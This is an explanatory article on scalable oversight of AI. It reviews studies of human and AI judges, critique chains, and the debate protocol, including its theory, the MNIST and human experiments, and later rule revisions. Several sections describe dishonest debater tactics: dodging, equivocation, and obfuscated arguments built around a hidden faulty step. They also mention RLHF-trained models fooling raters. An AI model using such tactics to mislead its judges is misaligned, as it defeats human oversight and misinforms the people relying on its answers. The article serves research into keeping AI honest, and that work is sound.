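After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research was somewhat informative. But on balance it misled them, including in a second wave of participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

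Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what you already believe. Participants may have found support for some of GPT-4's claims and become more confident in its conclusion. In one question, they had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Someone who looks up the word for "funeral" will find that GPT-4 translated it correctly, but both translations contain that word, so this doesn't help them choose.

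This experiment tests fairly directly the claim that an explanation makes a yes-or-no answer easier to judge, and the explanation didn't help. Ten other people, who used web search and never saw GPT-4's answer, also got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. This group was small and was recruited separately, so its results don't show that the explanations did harm.

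The list of research questions was also weak help, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a layperson well. A better critic might have helped more. In the smaller experiment, 192 people chatted with a model that was right on three of their four questions. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were more often right when the model was wrong, though not more accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues accept that their results concern simple methods and are only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

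They do rule out the easy hope that conscientious people with enough time will correct an AI whose mistakes sound plausible. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which they summarize, supports this. It found that when the AI was better at a task than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

### Critiques of critiques

A person who can't judge an answer may find it easier to judge a critique of the answer or, if that is too hard, a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) with 32 graduates and 64 exam questions of each of five kinds. Some participants solved the problems, others compared two solutions and gave their own answer, and others compared two of those comparisons.

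A comparison of critiques takes about as much work as producing five solutions. The last column therefore shows the best result from spending the same effort on either solutions or critiques and then taking a vote.

| Exam | Solving the problem | Comparing two solutions | Comparing two critiques | Best vote for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
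| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, people's confidence did not fall, and they usually took no longer. But most of the gain came from having several people work on each question. Comparing critiques beat a vote by more than one question out of 64 only in mathematics.

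The researchers then gave the same people solutions and critiques by two models that outperformed them on the chosen tasks. On hard mathematics questions, the participants got 43.8% right alone and the larger model got 63.3%. When participants compared two of the model's solutions, they got 68.8%, which was better than either had done alone. Reading the model's critiques raised this to 70.3%, but adding a further level of critiques lowered it to 65.6%. The extra level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and task.

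These results leave out the most worrying case, because Wen, Lou and colleagues dropped every question that the model always got wrong, along with those it always got right. On the remaining questions, a person could benefit from seeing that two solutions disagreed, but they would get no such warning if the model made the same mistake every time.

Models did poorly as critics of their own work. When only one of two solutions was right, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, and further rounds of critique didn't improve on this. It almost never reached the right answer when both solutions were wrong. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how they would perform.

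### When the AI is the better judge

In recursive reward modeling, people still give the verdict, however much help they get. Developers have increasingly handed that job to AI too. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the outputs, and its choices replace the human comparisons used in RLHF. An early example was Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), in which a model judged answers by a list of written principles. In this approach, people choose the principles and check the AI judge on samples, and the judge can produce as many verdicts as training needs.

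AI judges have also been used to evaluate research papers. Leike and colleagues' second example was an agent that writes such papers, and they expected evaluation to be easier there because scientists routinely review one another's work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference on AI. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organizers preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, and it measured opinions of the reviews rather than their correctness, which RLHF has shown can differ.

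*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, directly compared the accuracy of human and AI judges on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's model. The judges decided whether each sentence was accurate and could search the web. The AI judge examined every sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. The share of runs that agreed with that verdict measured its confidence.

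The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Helping the people with their share of the work raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, but only with the right kind of help. Showing them the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its opinion, worked best. When people also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied too heavily on the AI, much as Recchia's participants had. As people gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the kinds of help that included more of the AI's opinion made them less accurate.

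This division of labor is practical for sentences that careful people can check, and the researchers relied on such checks to know the right verdicts. It depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. By the study's figures, the AI judge made about 236 errors, and its confidence was above the cutoff for roughly 125 of them, so no person would have seen those sentences.

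## The debate game, its theory and its first experiment

A critic helps a human judge only if it reports the flaws it detects, and the models OpenAI trained to criticize summaries apparently left some out. One remedy is to reward a second AI system for exposing the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), six months before recursive reward modeling appeared. They suggested training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge.

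### The rules

The simplest version has two agents, Alice and Bob:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

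The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing the agent that said the most useful true thing. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. The method depends on the researchers' central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, false answers tend to lose, and the best strategy is to give a true answer and defend it well. Unlike a lawyer whose client is guilty, neither agent has to argue for a falsehood.

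The agents learn by self-play, as Go programs do. The same network can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. Otherwise, a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. A reward model can judge most games in place of a human. After training, developers can ask one agent for its answer without holding a debate.

### One path through the tree

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent doesn't expect anything more it could say to change the judge's mind.

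The full case for each destination is a large tree of considerations, such as beaches, prices and jet lag, each with its own replies and counter-replies. The debate follows only one path through this tree. That is enough if both agents play well, because each picks the line of argument that gives it the best chance of winning. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that her other objections would have failed too.

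This only works if the judge holds the agents to the line of argument they chose. If Alice's second statement is that Hawaii would be better still, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. An agent can also win by refuting any one of its opponent's points. Human judges may find that unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob.

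### How much a weak judge can decide

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, $H$, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, $H$ can answer questions in P, and by checking one agent's proposed solution it can answer those in NP. Like each further assistant in recursive reward modeling, each further turn in the debate adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula:

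$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

In words, Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until $H$ rules in her favor on question $q$.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. PSPACE includes all of P and NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves.

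Irving and colleagues prove this by citing a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written in the form of the formula above. The theorem holds because a debate can keep cutting a long computation in half. A program with 100 bits of memory has $2^{100}$ possible memory states (about $10^{30}$). Returning to an earlier state would trap it in a loop, so if it ever finishes, it does so within $2^{100}$ steps, which is more than any judge could follow.

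Alice claims that the program's final answer is "yes". To defend this, she states what the memory contains at the halfway point. If the program really answers "no", at least one half of her account is wrong. Either the memory never reaches the state she described, or that state doesn't lead to a "yes". Bob names a faulty half, Alice states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Alice's midpoints are the "there is" parts of the formula, and Bob's choices are the "for all" parts.

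Debates of this kind can't solve any problem outside PSPACE, because a computer could work through all the possible debates one at a time, reusing the same memory.

### Seven primes below 16

The same method works for counting primes. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice says there are seven, she has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob names the half where her count is wrong.

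| Range in dispute | Actual primes | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 below 8, 3 from 8 up | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 below 12, 2 from 12 up | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 below 14, 1 from 14 up | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | Must call 14 or 15 prime | That number |

Alice loses, because 14 is 2 × 7 and 15 is 3 × 5. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, for instance by claiming five primes below 8. But if her total is too high, her count for at least one half must be too high, so Bob always has a false count to challenge. If she had said six and divided it correctly, both counts would have been true and Bob could not have successfully challenged either.

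The judge only adds small numbers and checks whether one number is prime. A debate over how many primes are below $2^{100}$, a 31-digit number, needs only 100 rounds. The debaters do the harder computation, because Bob can name the wrong half only if he knows how many primes it contains. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about $2^{50}$ steps, or a quadrillion, to count all the primes below $2^{100}$.

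### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If their power is limited, Bob may be sure that Alice's total is wrong but unable to tell which half contains the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this problem of "obfuscated arguments", identified in 2020, led researchers to revise the rules.

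The PSPACE result also assumes that both agents play optimally. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that training won't necessarily find a winning strategy just because one exists. In their model, the agents don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from one verdict per debate. They constructed a case in which two opponents, each pursuing a sensible goal, can get half of all answers wrong indefinitely, while two agents that cooperate make at most one mistake. They also doubt that an AI's main advantage over people will be carrying out enormous computations. They think it is more likely to be knowing facts that people haven't learned, which the PSPACE result doesn't cover.

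The third assumption is that the judge never makes mistakes. In the prime-counting debate, the verdict depends on one check at the end, so a single mistake in that check can reverse it. Lechner and colleagues found that in some cases the judge's errors also multiply the agents' mistakes during training. Suppose the agents need to make $d$ mistakes to learn a task from a faultless judge. If the judge gets $k$ verdicts wrong, they may make a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, $k$ wrong labels eventually add little more than $k$ mistakes. The researchers built these worst cases on purpose. The cases show that the theorem doesn't guarantee successful training, but not that training will usually fail.

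In theory, debate needs little of the judge's time. In the protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation. The other, Bob, then points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to find the step Bob points to and three to check it. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

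Irving and colleagues called the whole argument an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every PSPACE problem. They took from it the idea that a judge's weakness need not limit what a system can learn to do.

### Debate and amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification better, and the two are nearly equivalent. A person using amplification could count the primes below 16 by asking for the number in each half and adding the answers. Splitting the halves until only single numbers remain produces a tree of 31 questions. A debate follows one path through the same tree, from the total down to a single number. In complexity theory, long games between opponents and deep trees of subquestions are two ways of defining PSPACE.

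Amplification and debate differ mainly in who chooses the subquestions. In amplification, a person or a model that imitates one chooses them, whereas in debate Bob does, and he wins by choosing the question that exposes a mistake. When Hugh forgot to ask about the people living along the tram line, nobody in the tree had a reason to remind him, but an opponent arguing against the tram's route would have had one.

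An opponent can also make the process much shorter. If a judge can compare any two vacation destinations, a debate in which each agent gives one answer is enough to find the best of a thousand, because Bob wins whenever he can name a better place than Alice did. Amplification would need about ten levels of pairwise comparisons.

Amplification can gain the same advantages if developers train the question-asking model to reveal inconsistencies in the answers, but then it is no longer purely imitation. Debate, like recursive reward modeling, brings back the risk of reward hacking because it rewards agents for persuading a judge.

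### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 couldn't hold a debate worth judging, so the first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time.

Both agents saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them. The winner was the agent whose digit the judge then rated more likely. The agents were untrained and relied on a search program, which played out 10,000 possible continuations before each move. The program could consult the judge freely, so the agents came close to the best possible play against that judge.

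The last two columns show the honest agent's win rate, averaged over games where it moved first and games where it moved second.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit at the start accounts for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four. In an example from OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which accompanied the paper, a liar tries to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing the curve at the bottom. The honest agent answers by revealing part of a stroke in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. Without commitment, the liar could switch to another digit with a stroke in that corner, and those pixels would no longer help. The honest agent would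 have to rule out all nine wrong digits at once.

The liar still had some advantage in the committed version, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest agent if any of them succeeded. Most successful lies were 8s and 9s. That may be because the agents could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest agent could not easily refute an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 has a stroke.

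OpenAI's explanation for the result is that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. This is plausible for digits, but it gives no reason to expect the same of arguments over economic policy. Unlike a person judging a debate, the judge also had no prior beliefs to protect, never had to follow a chain of reasoning, and saw only genuine evidence.

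The experiment also compared debate only with random pixels, so it can't show that having an opponent helped. A single agent choosing pixels unopposed, an arrangement known as consultancy, might have done as well. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later version of the experiment, tested this with judges that saw 4 of the 36 squares in each image. Against a judge trained only on random squares, as in 2018, debate led to correct answers 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than consultancy did, depending on the images. But debate beat the much simpler method of averaging the judge's predictions over every possible set of four squares by less than three points at best. When the judges were trained on the kind of evidence they would see and were given the agents' claims, debate and consultancy both reached about 94% accuracy on MNIST.

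So the opponent was useful mainly for protecting a naive judge from unusually misleading evidence. The PSPACE proof relies on a different mechanism, in which the debaters do computations that the judge can't do itself, and recognizing a legible digit doesn't require any such computations.

### Would honesty win in front of people?

Irving and colleagues devoted much of their paper to ways debate could fail. The first is that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Psychologists call the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, rather than by its logic, "belief bias." If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need premises that the judge rejects to refute it. The researchers suggested using several judges, selecting better ones or training them, but they didn't know whether any of this would be enough.

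Another worry is that the judge might not understand the subject. Suppose the question is whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says the lemma is fine. They narrow the dispute until only one small inference is left. A careful judge may be able to check that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what the technical words in it mean. Because Alice said this was the *first* mistake, she can't point to an earlier one if she loses. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this example, and the unease is justified because an inference can look valid to an outsider and still misuse a term.

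Some questions also don't narrow down well to a single claim. A forecast of how many people will use a new transit system involves chance at every step. Alice could describe a year in which each day's bad weather or breakdown is believable but the year as a whole is extremely improbable, so Bob can't win by pointing to a single day. The researchers had no general solution to this.

Training might cycle between honesty and lying. Once both agents are honest, neither gets practice at exposing lies, so both may forget how. One of them can then start lying again and win for a while. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents this, but there was no theory of when self-play would converge.

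Finally, Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They tried to make the debate less competitive but concluded that this seemed to make things worse. If both agents earn a reward when both appear honest, they can agree on the same lie. The researchers also noted that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool its reward function. Wen and colleagues later found an example of this, in which readers believed more wrong answers after a model was trained with RLHF. In a debate, an opponent gives the judge at least some chance of hearing what is wrong with an answer.

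### Running out of turns

Kovařík and Carey built a simple mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) to find out which questions debate gets right. They call a debate truth-promoting if the answer that wins under optimal play is always correct. In their "feature debates", which they based on the MNIST game, the world is a long list of facts. Each agent makes $N$ statements, each of which truthfully reveals one fact. The judge knows how likely each fact was beforehand and updates that estimate correctly, but ignores why the agents chose to reveal those facts.

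If the answer depends on no more than $N$ facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because either agent can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on $N+1$ facts, the debate's answer can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose all 20 bolts in a bridge are sound, but the judge thinks each one is as likely to be bad as good. Two agents debate whether all the bolts are sound, with ten turns each. The honest agent shows the judge ten good bolts, and the liar uses its turns to describe the paint. The judge calculates a 1 in 1,024 chance that the other ten bolts are sound and sides with the liar.

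Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs more evidence than the other. They describe two other kinds of trouble:

- Some questions are unstable. If the question is whether the number of bad bolts is odd, each new bolt can reverse the answer, so a judge who hasn't seen them all knows nothing.
- A liar can also stall, by raising alarming but harmless facts that each cost the honest agent a turn to explain.

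These failures arise partly because the model limits debaters to single facts. In an ordinary debate, the honest agent could claim that all 20 bolts are sound and challenge the liar to name a bad one. The judge would then need to inspect only that bolt. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success. Commitment served a similar purpose in the MNIST game by giving the honest agent a definite claim to attack.

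They also suggest a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the right answer. If the outcome changes a lot when the agents swap speaking order, the debate probably isn't a reliable guide to the truth. The six-pixel MNIST results fit this rule. When the liar could switch digits, the honest agent won 81.5% of games moving second and 67.4% moving first. When the liar had to commit to one digit, the gap shrank from about 14 points to three. But a small gap doesn't prove that a debate is reliable, since the liar in the bridge example wins whoever goes first.

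### Replacing the machines with people

Neither the theorem nor the image classifier could show whether people are good enough judges. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed testing this before AI systems could debate in ordinary language, by having people play both debaters and the judge. They suspected that if the judge's ability was above some threshold, honest arguments would win and biases would shrink, but that below it the AI debaters would learn to exploit the judge's biases and the answers would get worse. Nobody knew which side of the threshold people were on, or whether there was a clear threshold.

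They hoped to find or train "superjudges" by following the example of forecasting research, which had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and that short training improves forecasts. Aligning a very advanced system might take tens of thousands of people and millions of short judgments, so they wanted the work to start early.

OpenAI staff had already played a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The players can tell the judge anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. The honest player usually won. In one example, the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would continue past the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the dispute narrows until one pixel can settle it.

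Irving and Askell warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. A judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to list details of the picture, because people can't invent consistent details that fast, though an AI system might be able to.

They also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with non-experts as judges. In the first, about whether two classes of problems are probably equal, even the judge who had been in the room chose the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. In the second, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, they let the judge interrupt with questions. Each expert could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest expert.

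Two informal debates can't establish much, but the first exposed a gap in the theory, which assumes that the judge always understands the question. The experts' lack of practice at lying was also a problem. Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that would make a method look safe when it wasn't, and a debate is likely to do that if the person assigned to lie is bad at it.

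## False arguments that neither side can refute, and revised debate rules

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI studied how well a skilled liar could do in a debate. People held debates, and whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules and tried again (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020).

### An iceberg with a bubble in it

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a firm grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when floating ice containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). Two people who understood the physics defended different answers, one right and one wrong, before a judge who didn't understand it. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The aim was to make lying a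 clearly losing strategy, so a small statistical edge for honesty would not have been enough.

In the first debates, debaters could write whatever they liked. Even bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably identify the honest side, because dishonest debaters were evasive. For example, one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if some parts of the ice were denser than others. The opponent asked what that meant and then raised a new question.

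In a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said that better reading comprehension wouldn't solve this. Someone who knows no physics and hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to look into. The debaters do know, and the team tried to write rules that used their knowledge.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Each new round covers a single disputed objection from the last one |
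| Framing the problem in a misleading way | Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, then both write objections |
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | Debaters can dispute which answer the claims support |
| Returning to the same point so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next point to debate costs part of a debater's score |
| Claiming slightly too much certainty | Scores depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |
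| Using a phrase in two senses | Debaters can question an earlier copy of their opponent |

Debaters give up points to choose the topic. An honest debater wins those points back because the choice eventually leads to a visible mistake, while a liar who keeps choosing finds no mistake and loses them. The new scoring rule deals with cases where the right answer is uncertain. If the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely and the liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better in the 98% of cases where the claim is true, so the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

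### Questioning an earlier copy

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In the iceberg debate, one dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but they don't displace more. Whichever half of the argument the honest debater attacked, the liar chose the meaning that made that half true. Explaining the trick within the 250-character limit for each argument often didn't work.

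Barnes first considered having debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would be impossibly long. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that hadn't seen the later part of the debate, and this became cross-examination. The software saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can then ask that copy what an ambiguous term meant, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy hasn't seen which half of its argument is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. The opponent can ask several times. If the answers are always the same, the opponent knows which half is false and attacks that one. If they vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

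Because people can't be copied, the human debaters could only approximate the rule. When a debater's answer surprised the other side, the debaters went back to the original statement, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there.

Cross-examination also strengthened the theory. In the 2018 proof, Alice describes to the judge what a computer's memory contains at the midpoint of a computation. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, any short description of it is ambiguous, but cross-examination lets Bob get a definite answer about whichever part he needs. Debaters with unlimited computing power could then settle problems in NEXP, a class that contains all of PSPACE and probably much more.

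### One bad step in a hundred

The new rules did not prevent one dishonest tactic, which was to make a false argument whose mistake the opponent couldn't find. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't fault it. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both streams would reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one stream would go farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that the Bernoulli argument contained a mistake but couldn't find it.

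*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) used the term "obfuscated argument" for a false argument that neither debater can refute. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are faulty, and neither knows which.

They also described how to build such an argument. To defend a false claim, F, a liar picks another claim, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The liar then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new claim that is equally uncertain. Seven rounds produce 128 statements, of which exactly one is false, and each has a better than 99% chance of being true.

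Judges therefore learn little when no step looks wrong. Take an argument with 100 steps that each look 99% certain. If mistakes occur independently, the chance that all 100 steps are sound is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If a liar has built the argument around exactly one faulty step, the chance is zero, although each step looks just as good. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find nothing wrong with the liar's argument 90% of the time. A sound argument always passes that test, so if an argument passes, a judge who started out undecided should be only about 53% confident that it is sound.

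In the 2018 game, Bob knew which half of Alice's account was false because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, he has to guess which half is false each time. In an argument with 128 steps, he needs seven correct guesses to reach the faulty step, which happens in 1 debate out of 128. In the other 127, he ends up challenging a true statement and loses.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, provides a clear example. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A liar can still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that this is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to say which range contains a factor.

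Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, since an honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind a short test is much easier than factoring. They found it harder to tell honest physics arguments from obfuscated ones. Two honest arguments ran to around 30 statements each with less than half of the tree written out, and a mistake in any one of many statements could have undermined the whole argument. A dishonest debater can therefore say the same thing about an honest argument that an honest debater says about an obfuscated one, which is that it contains a mistake the debater can't locate. Judges who trust every argument that nobody can fault will let obfuscated arguments win, but distrusting all long arguments would lead them to reject many honest ones.

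Iterated amplification has the same weakness as debate. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably, and no one can tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without examining all of it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited power can establish only what they could prove by writing out the whole argument, which is much less than the two had hoped. An expert is often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on an intuition, built from seeing hundreds of similar problems, about which approaches work. A model's knowledge may also be hard to write out this way if it consists of patterns that held up throughout its training data.

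There is little evidence that obfuscated arguments are common. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of them and judged that someone with practice could produce them in general, but had not firmly shown this by experiment or systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Some of the mechanics arguments looked a little suspicious to Barnes, but a similar argument about quantum physics would not have. The debates show that people can come up with obfuscated arguments without trying to, but not how often a model trained to win would use them.

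### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a repair in which Alice writes out every step of her argument. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. Because Bob can check the steps one at a time, he never has to guess which half of an unwritten argument contains the mistake.

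The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only modestly more computing power than the reasoning itself requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice searches for studies, leaves out those with clear flaws in their methods and combines the rest. For each study she leaves out, she states how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them say it is.

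The theorem assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole argument, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgments. Because people don't always agree, the theorem also limits how sensitive the conclusion can be to their answers. If the chance that people say yes to any question shifts by one percentage point, the chance of reaching a given conclusion must shift by no more than $K$ points. The number of human judgments needed grows with $K^2$. In a long argument where every step matters, $K$ can be as large as the number of steps, and then the method saves no human effort.

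Even in the best case, $K = 1$, the published protocol would need about 20 million judgments of the one disputed step, because it has to measure people's opinions to within a fraction of a percentage point. It is only a proof of principle, and a version designed for practical use could presumably use far fewer.

A literature review fits these assumptions fairly well, since someone could list every study and the reason for including it, but expert intuition doesn't fit them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument short enough for another AI to check may be far too long for an AI to write out in a form people can check. Debaters would then again explore only part of an argument tree that no one has written out, and obfuscation arises under those conditions.

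### Putting odds on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to the tree but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers a question, and Bob states how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
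4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They continue with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly said whether his probability was too high or too low, and loses points if she was wrong. At the last level, the scoring compares Bob's probability with a person's verdict. At earlier levels, it compares his probability for a claim with the probability implied by his later estimates for the claim's parts.

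Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can give each part a 75% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance. Alice then picks a part at random and says that 75% is too low. When a person judges that part, she gains 25 points if it is true and loses 75 if it is false. On average, she gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. If all four parts were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 25 points every time.

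But Bob can also spread unjustified doubt over a sound argument. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps, he can claim that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. This lets him reject a true conclusion while being off by only one percentage point on each step, so an honest Alice gains almost nothing by correcting him.

The theorem therefore adds a condition called stability. Suppose each part's answer is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if

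$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho \times \varepsilon$$

When $\rho$ is small, slight doubts about the parts of a claim cannot overturn the whole. A chain in which all 100 steps must hold has a $\rho$ of 100, while the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did, has a $\rho$ of only 4. Bob has to cast doubt on a quarter of the favorable studies to overturn the claim about the drug, which gives Alice much larger errors to correct.

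An honest Alice can win if she can answer every subquestion correctly and knows at least one stable way to split the claim. Even when the argument is unstable, an honest Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice's average reward over many questions with only moderately more computing power than she has. The rules therefore err on the side of rejecting unstable arguments, even true ones.

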